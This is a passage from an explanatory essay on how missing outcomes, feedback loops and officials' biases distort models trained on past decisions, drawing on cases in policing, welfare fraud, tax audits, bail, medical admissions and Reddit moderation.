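The method is reasonable when officials agree because of their expertise. But they can also agree because they share a prejudice, which the method would then record as a fact about what happened. De-Arteaga and colleagues left that case to later work.

Disagreement between officials can be useful too. A defendant whom one judge jailed might have gone free before another, so if cases are assigned at random, the lenient judge's record provides information about people like those the strict judge jailed. Suppose judge A releases 90 of every 100 defendants and 9 of them miss court. If all 100 had been released, the share missing court would have been between 9%, if none of the 10 in jail would have missed it, and 19%, if all of them would have. Judge B releases 70, of whom 6 miss court, which gives a range of 6% to 36%. Both judges see the same kind of defendants, so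 the true rate must lie in both ranges. Judge A's range falls entirely within judge B's, so judge B's record doesn't narrow it further.

A single estimate requires a stronger assumption. Judge A releases 20 more people than judge B and has 3 more missed dates, which suggests that 15% of people would miss a date if released. This treats the 20 people on whom the judges differ as typical of all 100. Chen and colleagues show that the estimate is correct only if, among people with the same file, the effect of a different judge on the chance of release is unrelated to risks that the file leaves out. They think this is often implausible. The people on whom judges differ are presumably the borderline ones, so it would be a coincidence if their average risk matched everyone's.

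Chen and colleagues tested both approaches on 10,459 home loans with known repayment outcomes. They simulated ten loan officers who rejected applications partly on information hidden from the model, then deleted the outcomes of the rejected loans. Reweighting did about as well as no correction. Training the model to do well in the worst case within the range worked better, and its advantage grew as the hidden information mattered more. It even beat the single-number method when that method's assumption held, perhaps because the single number is hard to estimate reliably.

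Ranges are sometimes too wide to be useful. Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth (2025), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments*, reanalyzed New York bail decisions without assuming that judges rank defendants in the same order. They got a fairly informative range for a policy of releasing everyone. For a quota that makes the stricter 90% of judges release as many people as the most lenient 10%, the data ruled out nothing. The stricter judges might meet the quota by releasing only people whom no judge had ever released, and there are no recorded outcomes for such people. The range became informative once the researchers limited how often judges could disagree, using data on panels in São Paulo whose members rule on the same cases.

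An institution may not need to know the true error rate to tell whether another rule would be better. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, work out when past records are enough to tell. They fill in every missing outcome in whatever way makes the current rule correct. Sometimes another rule still makes fewer errors for each of two groups, without widening the gap between their approval rates. That rule must then be better whatever the missing outcomes are.

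This could help a regulator, because whether an employer could have used a less discriminatory alternative matters under US employment law. If the method finds no better rule, that is only weak evidence that none exists, because the method resolves every uncertainty in the current rule's favor. It also needs observed examples of each outcome for every kind of case, so it can't be used for New Hampshire's murder defendants. Liu and colleagues have not yet published an application to real data.

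### When past findings decide where to look

All these methods treat the record as fixed, but institutions keep adding to it, and what they add depends on what they already believe.

*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) considers a lender that cannot tell its applicants apart and learns how often they repay only by making loans. If the lender values future profits less than present ones, its best policy is to be lenient at first, because early loans also show how often applicants repay, and to stop lending for good if the results get bad enough. Once it stops, it learns nothing more about repayment, so an unlucky run of defaults can permanently shut out people who would mostly have repaid. A lender that cares only about its average profit over an unlimited future should always accept some applicants.

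A milder version of this can happen even when no one is shut out. Suppose two groups of 500 people each have a fraud rate of 5%. Inspectors open 100 files in the first group and find 5 cases, then open 20 in the second and find 1. Dividing cases by group size makes the first group look five times worse, at 1% against 0.2%, even though inspectors found fraud in 5% of the files they opened in each group.

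If the agency divides next year's 120 inspections in proportion to the cases it found, it will again open 100 files and 20, and should expect to find 5 cases and 1. The original imbalance continues indefinitely, whatever caused it, and each year's results appear to justify it.

Small real differences between groups cause a different problem. If the second group's fraud rate is 5.5%, half a percentage point higher than the first group's, the ratio of inspections shifts toward the second group by a factor of 1.1 each year. The split is even after about 17 years, but the shift continues, and after about 41 years the second group gets ten times as many inspections as the first.

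In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) prove similar results for police patrols using an urn model, a standard tool in probability theory. One officer covers two areas. The urn contains a red ball for each past incident in area A and a black ball for each one in area B. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that color goes into the urn.

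When the two areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls eventually settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on how many balls of each color the urn started with. If it started with one of each, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. When the crime rates are 10% and 11%, the officer ends up spending all their time in the area with the higher rate, although a split proportional to the crime rates would give it about 52%.

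Police also learn about crime from residents, who can report it whether or not an officer is nearby. These reports greatly reduce the model's error. If reports and discoveries count equally and both reflect the true crime rates, the model sends the officer to the 11% area about 54% of the time. Ensign and colleagues stress that some error remains. A bigger worry in practice is that residents of some areas may report less of the crime they see.

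### Drug arrests in Oakland

Kristian Lum and William Isaac had already simulated this kind of loop with real police records in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They combined a model of Oakland's population with a national health survey to estimate where drug users lived, and compared the result with 2010 police records. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest.

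Lum and Isaac then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a large vendor of policing software, on these records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. This run had no feedback, so the disparity came from the old records. In a second run, they assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the software sent them, and fed those extra crimes back into it. The software then predicted that a growing share of crime would occur in the places it had already targeted.

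Critics objected that PredPol didn't predict drug crime, and that people don't always use drugs at home. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights data group HRDAG, Lum replied that she and Isaac chose drug crime because health surveys offer an independent check on police records. She thought home addresses were a reasonable guide because about 65% of the incidents were for possession. The second simulation doesn't depend on the survey, though it relies on the assumed 20%.

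Ensign and colleagues applied their urn model to the Oakland figures. The area with the most recorded drug incidents had 609, and a randomly chosen area had 7. Estimated daily drug use differed far less, at 3.69 incidents against 2.36. Dividing patrols in proportion to estimated use would send 61% to the first area, but when the model was updated only with crime that patrols discovered, it allocated all of them there.

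Feedback loops may be less regular in a real city. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) tested three systems on crime data from Baltimore. Bias between neighborhoods tended to grow in most scenarios, but it could stop growing when the pattern of reported and discovered crime shifted and drew police attention elsewhere. Racial bias grew less often. PredPol was generally the fairest and most accurate of the three on average, but its bias usually grew fastest, so a short trial could make it look fairer than it would be over time.

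### How to stop the loop

Ensign and colleagues propose to fix this by discounting discovered crimes according to how heavily police patrolled each area. If one area gets 90% of patrols, the system discards 90% of the crimes discovered there and only 10% of those discovered in the other area. In the fraud example, the first group got five-sixths of the inspections, so the agency would discard five-sixths of its 5 cases and one-sixth of the second group's single case. That leaves an average of 0.83 cases in each group, so the groups correctly look equal.

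The filter applies only to the data going into the software, so the software doesn't have to change. When Ensign and colleagues filtered PredPol's data this way, its forecasts for Oakland were still noisy, but they varied around the correct split instead of drifting away from it.

The filter works only if each area keeps getting some patrols, because otherwise there is no data from that area to reweight. Officers must also discover crime at the rate it occurs, so the filter won't help if they stop more people per hour in one neighborhood than in another. Crimes that residents report need different treatment because police didn't find them by choosing where to patrol, and those reports must also reflect true crime rates. Ensign and colleagues warn that their solution might not work if these assumptions fail, and they cite considerable evidence that crime reporting is skewed by area and type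 of crime.

An agency can avoid some of these conditions by choosing some of its inspections at random, as tax authorities do with some audits. Whether or not it does this, it has to record the inspections that found nothing. Suppose the records list only the fraud cases, 5 in one group and 1 in another. If inspectors opened 100 files in the first group and 20 in the second, they found fraud at the same rate in both. If they opened 60 in each, the rate was five times as high in the first group. The records would look the same in either case.

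## Bias carried over from officials' decisions

If officials judge some people more harshly than others in the same position, a model trained on their rulings will tend to do the same. Random inspections and complete records can show an agency what it has been missing, but they don't fix this problem. Inherited bias is a consistent error, unlike noise, which is inconsistency without a pattern, as when two officials disagree about the same file or one official is stricter on some days than on others.

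Suppose the correct score for a tenant's application is 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1. The housing officials score tenants with foreign names 0.1 too low on average, and each official's score also varies at random. Call the shared bias b, the variance of the random part s² and the number of officials n. If a model predicts the average of their scores, its expected squared error is

b² + s²/n

The error is b² + s²/n, where b is the bias the officials share, s² is the variance of their individual errors, and n is the number of officials. Adding officials shrinks only the second term. With b = 0.1 and s² = 0.09, the error is 0.10 for one official and 0.0109 for 100, and it can't fall below 0.01 however many are added.

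That is a big improvement, but the tenant with the foreign name may be worse off. Suppose the office accepts applications that score above 0.55 and the random part follows a bell curve. A single official then accepts her 43% of the time and an equally deserving tenant without a foreign name 57% of the time. A model that averages 100 officials accepts her about 5% of the time and the other tenant about 95%, because averaging removes most of the inconsistency that had led officials to accept many tenants like her.

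A model can learn an official's full bias only if the other officials share it or if that official handles a distinct group of files. If one official in ten takes 0.1 off the scores of a certain group of tenants and the office assigns files at random, that group's average score drops by only 0.01. If that official handles every file from one neighborhood, the model can learn the whole penalty for that neighborhood. The files must also contain something related to the trait the officials penalize. If officials mark tenants down for an accent and nothing in the files relates to accents, the model can't distinguish those tenants from the others and scores everyone slightly too low.

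### A program built to match the selectors

In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London had about 2,000 applicants a year and interviewed roughly a quarter of them. Dr Franglen, a member of staff, had written a program to choose whom to interview. It was meant to save work and remove inconsistencies, or noise, between admissions staff. Franglen studied how the staff made their choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's grades. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a medical journal editorial that the AI Incident Database reprints, gives the fullest short account.

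The application form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from racial minorities were less likely to get an interview, regardless of their academic record. In December 1986 two senior lecturers, Dr Burke and Dr Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, an official body with powers under the Race Relations Act. The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. The school made offers to about 70% of the people it interviewed, so at the same rate these 60 applicants would have received around 40 offers a year.

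Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program added no new bias and only reflected existing bias. This may understate the program's effect. Selectors who disagree with each other sometimes let through an applicant whom most of them would reject, and using a single formula removes that chance.

The problem went beyond Franglen's admissions program at St George's. The school admitted more minority students than most London medical schools, with non-European names making up 12% of its students, against 5% at Westminster Medical School. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* later studied 6,901 people who applied to the UK's 28 medical schools in 1990. After allowing for qualifications and some other differences, applicants from ethnic minorities were 1.46 times less likely to get in. A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, which suggests that selectors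 were reacting to names, as Franglen's program had.

The commission recommended that staff who use such a program find out what it contains, and that no stage of selection be left to one person alone. It also wanted the national application form to ask about race, because otherwise nobody could compare the racial makeup of the people who applied with that of the people who got in. The school offered places to three applicants it had rejected.

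### Welfare investigations in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

The selectors at St George's had graded every applicant, but welfare departments investigate only some recipients. The departments' labels therefore reflect the choice of whom to investigate as well as what the investigators concluded.

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a model to pick about 1,000 welfare recipients a year for investigation. The city trained it on data about people it had already investigated, each labeled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". Honest mistakes counted as fraud. Some of these people had been chosen at random, while others had been investigated because of anonymous tips or as part of "theme" investigations, which might cover a group such as all young men on welfare in one neighborhood. The training data later included people the model itself had picked.

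About half the people in that data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in the random sample. Only 52 people in the data were under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880, yet age was by far the model's most important input. The 315 inputs also included caseworkers' personal assessments, even comments on appearance, so an official's prejudice could enter the model through its inputs as well as its labels.

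Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and ran it on altered copies of the training data. In one copy everyone was a man and in another everyone was a woman, with all other details unchanged. The model was 1.25 times as likely to rate the women high-risk. In a similar test of language skills, it was 2.2 times as likely to rate people high-risk when they were given poor Dutch instead of strong Dutch. A profile of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to get a high-risk rating as one of a single Dutch man. The city's own evaluation found the model only 50% more accurate than picking people at random.

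These tests show that the model treated otherwise identical people differently, but they can't show that caseworkers were prejudiced. The city withheld the fraud labels, so Lighthouse Reports couldn't check whether the model made more mistakes about women, or about people with poor Dutch, than about others. The way the city chose its cases alone might explain the pattern. If women mostly entered the data through tips, and tips uncovered more violations than theme investigations did, the model would associate women with fraud even if investigators had judged every file correctly.

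Rotterdam reached similar conclusions from its own testing and changed the inputs four times before suspending the model in 2021. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the city could have identified the bias beforehand by examining the model's categories against the history of Dutch welfare. That seems right for an input like language skills, although a city can't learn from history how large the effect will be.

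Amsterdam tried hard to avoid such bias in Smart Check, its model for predicting which welfare applications deserved an investigation. None of the model's 15 inputs directly recorded gender, ethnicity or another legally protected characteristic. The training data again came from past investigations, and the city admitted that the labels were open to interpretation. More than half the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", although staff normally flagged only about 7% of people.

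According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city measured bias by comparing the share of each group that its welfare fraud model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By this measure, the original model was biased against non-Dutch applicants, wrongly flagging 17.7% of them compared with 13.7% of Dutch applicants. But among the applicants it flagged, 33% of the non-Dutch and 40% of the Dutch were flagged wrongly, which looks like bias against Dutch applicants.

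Both results are possible because the model flagged 53% of the non-Dutch and 35% of the Dutch, and officials had judged a larger share of the non-Dutch worth investigating. When two groups differ in this way, narrowing one gap tends to widen another. Whichever measure is used, human investigators decided which flags were wrong, and they may share the bias of the officials who produced the labels.

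The city first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Western nationals almost twice as often as Western nationals. The city then weakened the link between nationality and label by reweighting the training data. Among cases labelled worth investigating, it gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and among the other cases it did the reverse. On the same applications, the gap between Western and non-Western nationals almost disappeared, though the gap between full-time parents and other people grew.

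In a live trial from June to August 2023, the model screened every new application. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, which were barely more likely to find a problem than before. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the trial, had hoped the system would remove bias from the city's benefits, according to the Pulitzer Center. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* recounts that a council of welfare recipients had sharply criticized the project. The city shelved the project that November.

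The city's figures on its caseworkers make it doubtful that Smart Check learned its first bias from them and that reweighting then overcorrected. The caseworkers wrongly investigated women more often than men, and apparently Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch ones. So the original model was biased against foreigners when the current caseworkers seemed not to be, and the model's errors in the live trial went in the same directions as the caseworkers' errors. Older investigations may have been harsher on foreigners, or the choice of whom to investigate may have distorted the training data, but the published figures don't settle the question.

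### What the tax agency chose to look for

Researchers can use random investigations to separate some of these explanations. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied about 148 million US tax returns and 780,000 audits, plus nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, doesn't record race, so they estimated it from names and neighborhoods. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

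Much of the gap was among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports low-income workers. The researchers used the random audits to work out which of these claimants the IRS would have picked under other policies with the same overall audit rate.

| How the IRS picks credit claimants to audit | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its actual choices | 3.00% | 1.04% |
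| Largest overclaimed credits, with perfect knowledge | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, using a model's predictions | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest underreported tax, with perfect knowledge | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Largest underreported tax, using a model's predictions | 0.45% | 1.71% |

The gap reverses when the goal is to find the most underreported tax rather than overclaimed credits. The claimants who underreport the most tax usually hide business income, and they are disproportionately not Black. Black taxpayers more often claim a child who doesn't qualify, possibly because the rules stop people from claiming the child of an unmarried partner they live with. The IRS's main program for auditing these claimants looked for overclaimed credits, so it mostly found wrongly claimed children. Those audits cost about $23 each, compared with $370 for a return with substantial business income,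 but Elzayn and colleagues found that the extra tax detected by auditing business returns would far exceed the extra cost.

The models in the table were trained on random audits, so officials' choices of whom to audit could not have skewed their labels. The model that predicted overclaimed credits still produced nearly the same racial gap as the IRS. Better labels therefore wouldn't have helped much while the agency kept the same goal. An investigation into prejudiced staff would probably have found nothing, since the selection was largely automated and race wasn't an input.

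The goal doesn't explain the whole gap. If the IRS had known exactly who had overclaimed, the gap would still have been 1.1 percentage points, but the actual gap was almost 2. Elzayn and colleagues found signs that uneven prediction errors account for part of the difference. For example, the birth records that the IRS uses to check claims are more likely to lack a father's name when the child is on a Black taxpayer's return.

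### Faces and names in bail decisions

Officials can also have biases that nobody has thought to look for. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) trained a model to predict which defendants judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, would jail before trial. Given one jailed and one released defendant, the model rated the jailed one more likely to be jailed 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that saw only the mug shot did so 62.5% of the time, so the photo alone accounts for 12.5 of the 28 points above guessing, or 45%. On another standard measure, it accounts for 27%.

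These shares cover only the part of judges' behavior that a model can predict, which is small. The full model explained about 11% of the variation in decisions, and the photo about 3%. The rest is noise or depends on things judges heard in court. The photo's effect is still large compared with that of other facts. Judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the worst-rated photos 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the best-rated ones. The difference between violent and nonviolent charges was 4.8 points.

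To find out what the model had detected, the researchers altered synthetic faces to raise or lower its prediction and asked volunteers to describe what changed. Judges were more likely to release defendants with either of the two features the volunteers named, a well-groomed look or a heavier face. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society hadn't known about either pattern.

Judges could in principle be using defendants' faces to predict who will commit another crime. Ludwig and Mullainathan tested this by measuring how strongly judges responded to predicted risk of rearrest. For risk to explain the effect of the photo, faces would have to predict rearrest nearly twice as strongly overall as they did among released defendants. Nobody can observe rearrests among people in jail, but the link in that group would have to be almost five times as strong as among those released.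 Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively concluded that judges were making a mistake. The evidence isn't conclusive, since police also see faces when they decide whom to arrest, but that influence would have to account for a large gap.

A bail model that used photos would learn this mistake. Leaving photos out might largely prevent that, because the other details about a defendant seem to reveal little about whatever judges reacted to. Controlling for age, sex, race, skin color and some facial traits barely reduced the photo's predictive power.

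Names are harder to keep out of court records because they appear throughout the text. For *Are Models Trained on Indian Legal Data Fair?* (2023), Girhepuje, Goel and colleagues trained a simple model on 10,000 Hindi-language bail cases from the state of Uttar Pradesh, using five keywords and two crime categories from each case. Where a keyword was a Hindu or Muslim name, they swapped it for a name from the other religion and measured the change in the predicted chance that the court would deny bail. The change averaged 23.7 percentage points. It was 48 points for theft and 38 for dowry cases, but only 7 for murder and 5 for drugs.

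The direction of the effect also varied with the type of case. In murder cases where the model had denied bail, Hindu names changed its answer to release more often than Muslim names did. In dowry cases where it had granted bail, Hindu names changed its answer to denial more often. Girhepuje and colleagues read this as a bias against Muslims in the murder cases and against Hindus in the dowry cases. But they report the number of predictions that changed, not the share of names tried that caused a change. If they tried more Hindu names, those names would cause more changes in both directions, which is what they found. The model saw only seven words per case, so it may also have reacted to individual names more than to religion. The researchers say that the results don't indicate bias in India's courts, and that the model may simply have had more Hindu defendants to learn from.

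Counting words in judgments has similar problems. Wehnert, Ertas and De Luca (2024), in *Analyzing Bias in Swiss Federal Supreme Court Judgments*, looked for terms about social groups that appeared unusually often in successful or dismissed cases. Cases containing the German word for housewife succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 24% for the whole training set. The Italian word was associated with dismissal. Several words for disability were associated with success, perhaps because they appear in particular kinds of claim. A model could learn any of these associations, but judging which are unfair requires knowledge of the cases.

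### Is a model's bias easier to find and fix?

Some researchers see an advantage in putting biased judgments into a model. In *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* (2020), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues grant that algorithms can increase the risk of discrimination. But they argue that discrimination is very hard to detect when people make the decisions, while an algorithm has to be specific in a way people usually aren't, which gives investigators something to examine.

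The Rotterdam test supports the argument that bias is easier to detect in a model than in a person. A model can be given thousands of files twice with only the gender changed, whereas nobody could do this with a caseworker and expect honest answers. The faces study goes further because its model made no decisions and was used only to discover how judges were making theirs.

Bias of this kind is found only if someone looks for it and has the access to do so. Many staff at St George's did not know what the program contained, and those who did failed to report the bias. Collier (2020), in *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, recalls that most colleagues ostracized him after he reported it, and that he heard he had lost any chance of becoming a professor. Rotterdam's code included a script to test for disparities, but the city never ran it. Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years getting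 the city's materials, and got the training data only because the city had accidentally left it in a file. Outside auditors found that residents could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, according to a WIRED story on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's site. France's social security agency told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its own model for bias.

Human bias isn't always hard to measure. In *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) propose a method that works for both and apply it to 2.2 million police stops in New York between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black ones and 58% of the Hispanic ones. Among people whose recorded details were the same, the gap shrank to 3 or 4 percentage points. When Jung and colleagues instead compared people with the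 same estimated chance of carrying a weapon, the gap was about 15 points.

The two comparisons differ because officers could give "furtive movements" as a reason for a stop. The phrase was related to race but was a poor guide to who had a weapon, much like the job requirements in the Griggs case. A model trained to imitate these officers would learn to frisk people for furtive movements, and an auditor who changed only the race in each file might find no bias. The method of Jung and colleagues would catch the bias, though it relies on estimates, because officers find weapons only on people they frisk. The gap stayed large even when they allowed for sizable errors in those estimates. Their analysis was possible only because officers had to fill in a detailed form after every stop.

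Changing a biased model is much faster than retraining hundreds of officials, because the change takes effect in every later case. But Amsterdam found that such a change does little to guarantee that the bias is fixed. The city also gave up its best way to check the result, because the model completely replaced the caseworkers during the live trial, leaving no caseworker decisions to compare with the model's. Leaving a random tenth of that summer's applications with the caseworkers would have kept the comparison.

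## Moderation logs and disagreement among moderators

When two officials rule on the same file, it is easier to tell whether they differ because of bias, noise or honest disagreement. Welfare offices seldom arrange this, but it happens often on Reddit, a site made up of thousands of discussion forums called communities, because the volunteers who moderate a community can undo each other's decisions. Each community has a moderation log that records each removal or approval of a post or comment, the person or program that did it, and sometimes a reason.

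### From a log to a label

*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026), a study of these logs, describes a comment that a program called AutoModerator removed because it contained a listed word. One human moderator approved the comment, a second removed it again, and it stayed down. A developer who trains a model on the log usually needs one label per comment, and this one would be labelled "removed", the same as spam that no moderator ever approved.

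The label also depends on how the developer gets from several actions to one. Three common-sense rules can give different answers for the same log:

| Actions in the log | Last action | Majority of actions | Majority of human actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bot removes, Ana approves, Ben removes | Removed | Removed | Tie |
| Ana approves, Ben approves, Carla removes | Removed | Approved | Approved |
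| Bot removes | Removed | Removed | No ruling |

A media-matching bank records even less, because it stores only the fingerprint of content that someone ruled against. As a result, Facebook kept removing copies of a cartoon about police violence in Colombia while users were winning their appeals.

Many training sets record only whether a comment was still up when someone checked. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) describes 100 classifiers, each trained on comments that one community's moderators had removed and an equal number that they hadn't. Crossmod, a tool for Reddit moderators, pools classifiers like these to estimate how many of the communities would remove a new comment. The estimate shows disagreement between communities but not among the moderators within each one.

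The removals came from a collection that *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) also uses. Researchers saved comments as they appeared between May 2016 and March 2017, checked 24 hours later which ones moderators had removed, and collected about 2.8 million removed comments. A comment that a moderator restored after 30 hours still counts as removed. A comment that stayed up may have had a moderator's approval, or no moderator may have read it.

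Newer work uses the same kind of label. *MoMoE* (2025), a moderation system built from several specialized models, uses 10,000 comments from each of seven communities, each labeled true or false for removal. *Multilingual Content Moderation* (2023) labels 1.8 million comments from 56 communities as kept or removed, and lists moderators' biases among the task's difficulties.

Wikipedia editors can revert an article, which means returning it to an earlier version. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) treats any version that a revert wiped out as most likely damaging. Applied mechanically, this rule labels both sides of a dispute as vandals. Suppose one editor improves an article, a second undoes the change and a third restores it, so that the versions run A, B, A, B. The first B counts as damaging because the article went back to A, and the second A counts as damaging because the article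 then went back to B.

Models that detect damaging edits can also rely more on who made an edit than on what it changed. The developers of ORES, a service that scores Wikipedia edits, rescored one set of edits as if anonymous or newly registered editors had made all of them. *ORES* (2019) reports that one type of model then flagged nearly every edit as damaging, while another could still distinguish good edits from bad ones. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (2023) later found that ORES flagged anonymous editors at about 20 times the rate of registered editors. Anonymous editors do get reverted more often, but this ratio was much larger than the baseline. The paper's proposed model was still biased against anonymous editors, but much less so.

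*Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025) points out that reverts affect whether newcomers stay, so a biased model could reduce the number of editors in the long run. Newcomers who leave also can't make the good edits that would have shown the model to be wrong.

Labels made by one site's moderators can affect moderation on other sites. *The New York Times* gave Perspective API, a Google service that scores comments for other websites, 16 million moderated comments going back to 2007, along with the tags its moderators had written only for each other when they rejected comments. Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, report that other news outlets used the resulting score for how likely a comment was to be rejected. A former *Times* community editor told them that most rejected comments had a single tag, "inflammatory", and that the team would probably have used more specific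 tags had it known what they would be used for.

### Five years of Reddit logs

Alipour and colleagues collected 4,272,178 removals and approvals from 24 Reddit communities over five years. Humans took 55.9% of these actions and bots took the rest. In this study, a case is a comment and all the actions on it, and a case is disputed if two or more moderators took opposite actions. Disputed cases account for 578,251 actions, or 13.5% of the total.

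This is a share of actions, though the paper describes it as one case in seven. A disputed case has at least two actions, so at most about 289,000 of the 3.7 million comments in the logs, or 8%, were disputed. But undisputed comments averaged barely more than one action each, so for most comments nobody knows whether a second moderator would have agreed.

The paper's figures for bots are hard to reconcile. It reports that 46% of the actions in disputed cases belong to cases involving at least one bot, but also that 87% of disputes began with a bot and ended with a human. The first figure counts actions and the second counts disputes, but this difference can't plausibly explain the gap, because disputes among humans alone would then have to average more than 27 actions each. The figures would be consistent if the 87% covered only disputes involving a bot, but the paper presents it as a share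 of all disputes.

Bots clearly caused many disputes. When a bot acted first in a disputed case, it removed the comment 95% of the time, whereas humans who acted first approved it 69% of the time. Some of the bot removals were plain mistakes. In one gaming community, AutoModerator removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because a filter for transgender topics matched the letters "tren".

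Other removals had little to do with the comment. Almost 40% of comments entered the logs because moderators had put the whole thread under review. Some moderators said they removed comments in bulk to avoid intervention by Reddit's staff, who in extreme cases can shut a community down or replace its moderators. A model trained on these logs would treat the comments as examples of bad behavior. Developers could filter them out if the logs explained each removal, but only 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments had a usable reason.

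Among cases with a recorded reason, trolling accounted for almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones. Harassment and "brigading", in which users of one community enter another as a group to disrupt it, were also more common in disputed cases. Formatting violations made up almost 11% of undisputed cases, which makes sense because rules such as a limit on title length leave little room for disagreement.

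Across 11,587 pairs in which one human moderator reversed another, the moderator who made the reversal had been in the job an average of 51 days longer. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced moderators. Rank could also explain it, since a new moderator may hesitate to overrule a senior one, whether or not the senior one is right. Under either explanation, the study counts the senior moderator's view as correct somewhat more often, because it treats the last action in each case as the correct answer.

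These 24 communities chose to publish their logs, and most discuss politics or other controversial subjects, so disputes may be more or less common elsewhere. The researchers also excluded data from after November 30, 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to avoid changes in moderation caused by language models. The study's data on bots is therefore weak evidence about the moderation tools that communities use now.

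### Predicting who acts last

The study then tested six language models on 24,000 of these cases, half of them disputed, with equal numbers of final removals and approvals. Each model received the community's name, description and rules, along with the comment, and had to output "approve" or "remove".

The study scores the answers by macro-F1. F1 measures how well a model handles one type of answer:

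F1 = 2 × correct answers of that type / (times the model gave that answer + times it was the right answer)

Suppose moderators removed 50 of 100 comments and approved the other 50. A model labels 45 comments "remove", 28 of them correctly, so its F1 for removals is 56/95, or 0.59. It labels the other 55 "approve", 33 of them correctly, so its F1 for approvals is 66/105, or 0.63. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.61. Approving all 100 comments would score 0.33. Tossing a coin would score about 0.5, or slightly less if the split between removals and approvals were uneven.

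The six models were mediocre at predicting rulings in undisputed cases that only humans had handled, and no better than chance at predicting how disputes among humans ended. Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, scored 0.61 on the undisputed cases and 0.51 on the disputes. The other five models scored between 0.58 and 0.60 on the undisputed cases and between 0.39 and 0.52 on the disputes.

The models did almost as well on disputes involving a bot, at 0.56 to 0.60, presumably because a keyword filter's mistakes are easy to spot. But they scored as low on undisputed bot actions as on human disputes. Many of these undisputed actions may be mistaken removals that no human checked. A bot may also have acted on information the models didn't have, such as the age of the user's account.

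None of these six models had learned from the communities' earlier rulings. The researchers therefore also trained a smaller model on the sampled cases and measured how much a comment's text helped it predict the final action in cases it hadn't seen:

PVI = log₂ P(final action | text) − log₂ P(final action)

With equal numbers of removals and approvals, a case scores about 0.85 if the model assigns the recorded action a 90% probability, and about −2.3 if it assigns 10%. Cases that human moderators disputed scored lower than undisputed human cases across almost the whole range, so they were harder to predict even for a model trained on similar cases.

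Alipour and colleagues suggest that more capable models may not solve this. They tested six models from 2025 or earlier and gave none of them the thread around the comment, so a current model with the full conversation might well do better on sarcasm or trolling. But when one moderator approves a comment and another removes it, any answer matches one of their decisions. The score then depends on who acted last, which no person or model could reliably work out from the comment.

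### Training on men's and women's judgments

Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017), in *Like trainer, like bot?*, ran an early controlled test of how a model changes when different people supply the labels, which Reddit's logs can't show. They used 100,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, each rated for toxicity by ten paid online workers. They trained ten classifiers on men's ratings, ten on women's and ten on a balanced mix, then tested them all on new comments rated by men, by women or by both.

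| | Share caught of comments that men rated toxic | Share caught of comments that women rated toxic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifiers trained on men's ratings | 46% | 42% |
| Classifiers trained on women's ratings | 47% | 43% |

The classifiers' results differed by four percentage points depending on whose judgments defined toxicity in the test, and by one point depending on whose ratings were used for training. Even the classifiers trained on women's ratings matched men's judgments better than women's. Women agreed with each other slightly less than men did, which would make their collective judgment harder to learn.

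The paper's figures indicate that the classifiers missed more of the comments women had found toxic and were about equally good at leaving acceptable comments alone whichever group had rated them. The paper instead describes the problem as more false positives for women, meaning that the classifiers flagged comments women had found acceptable.

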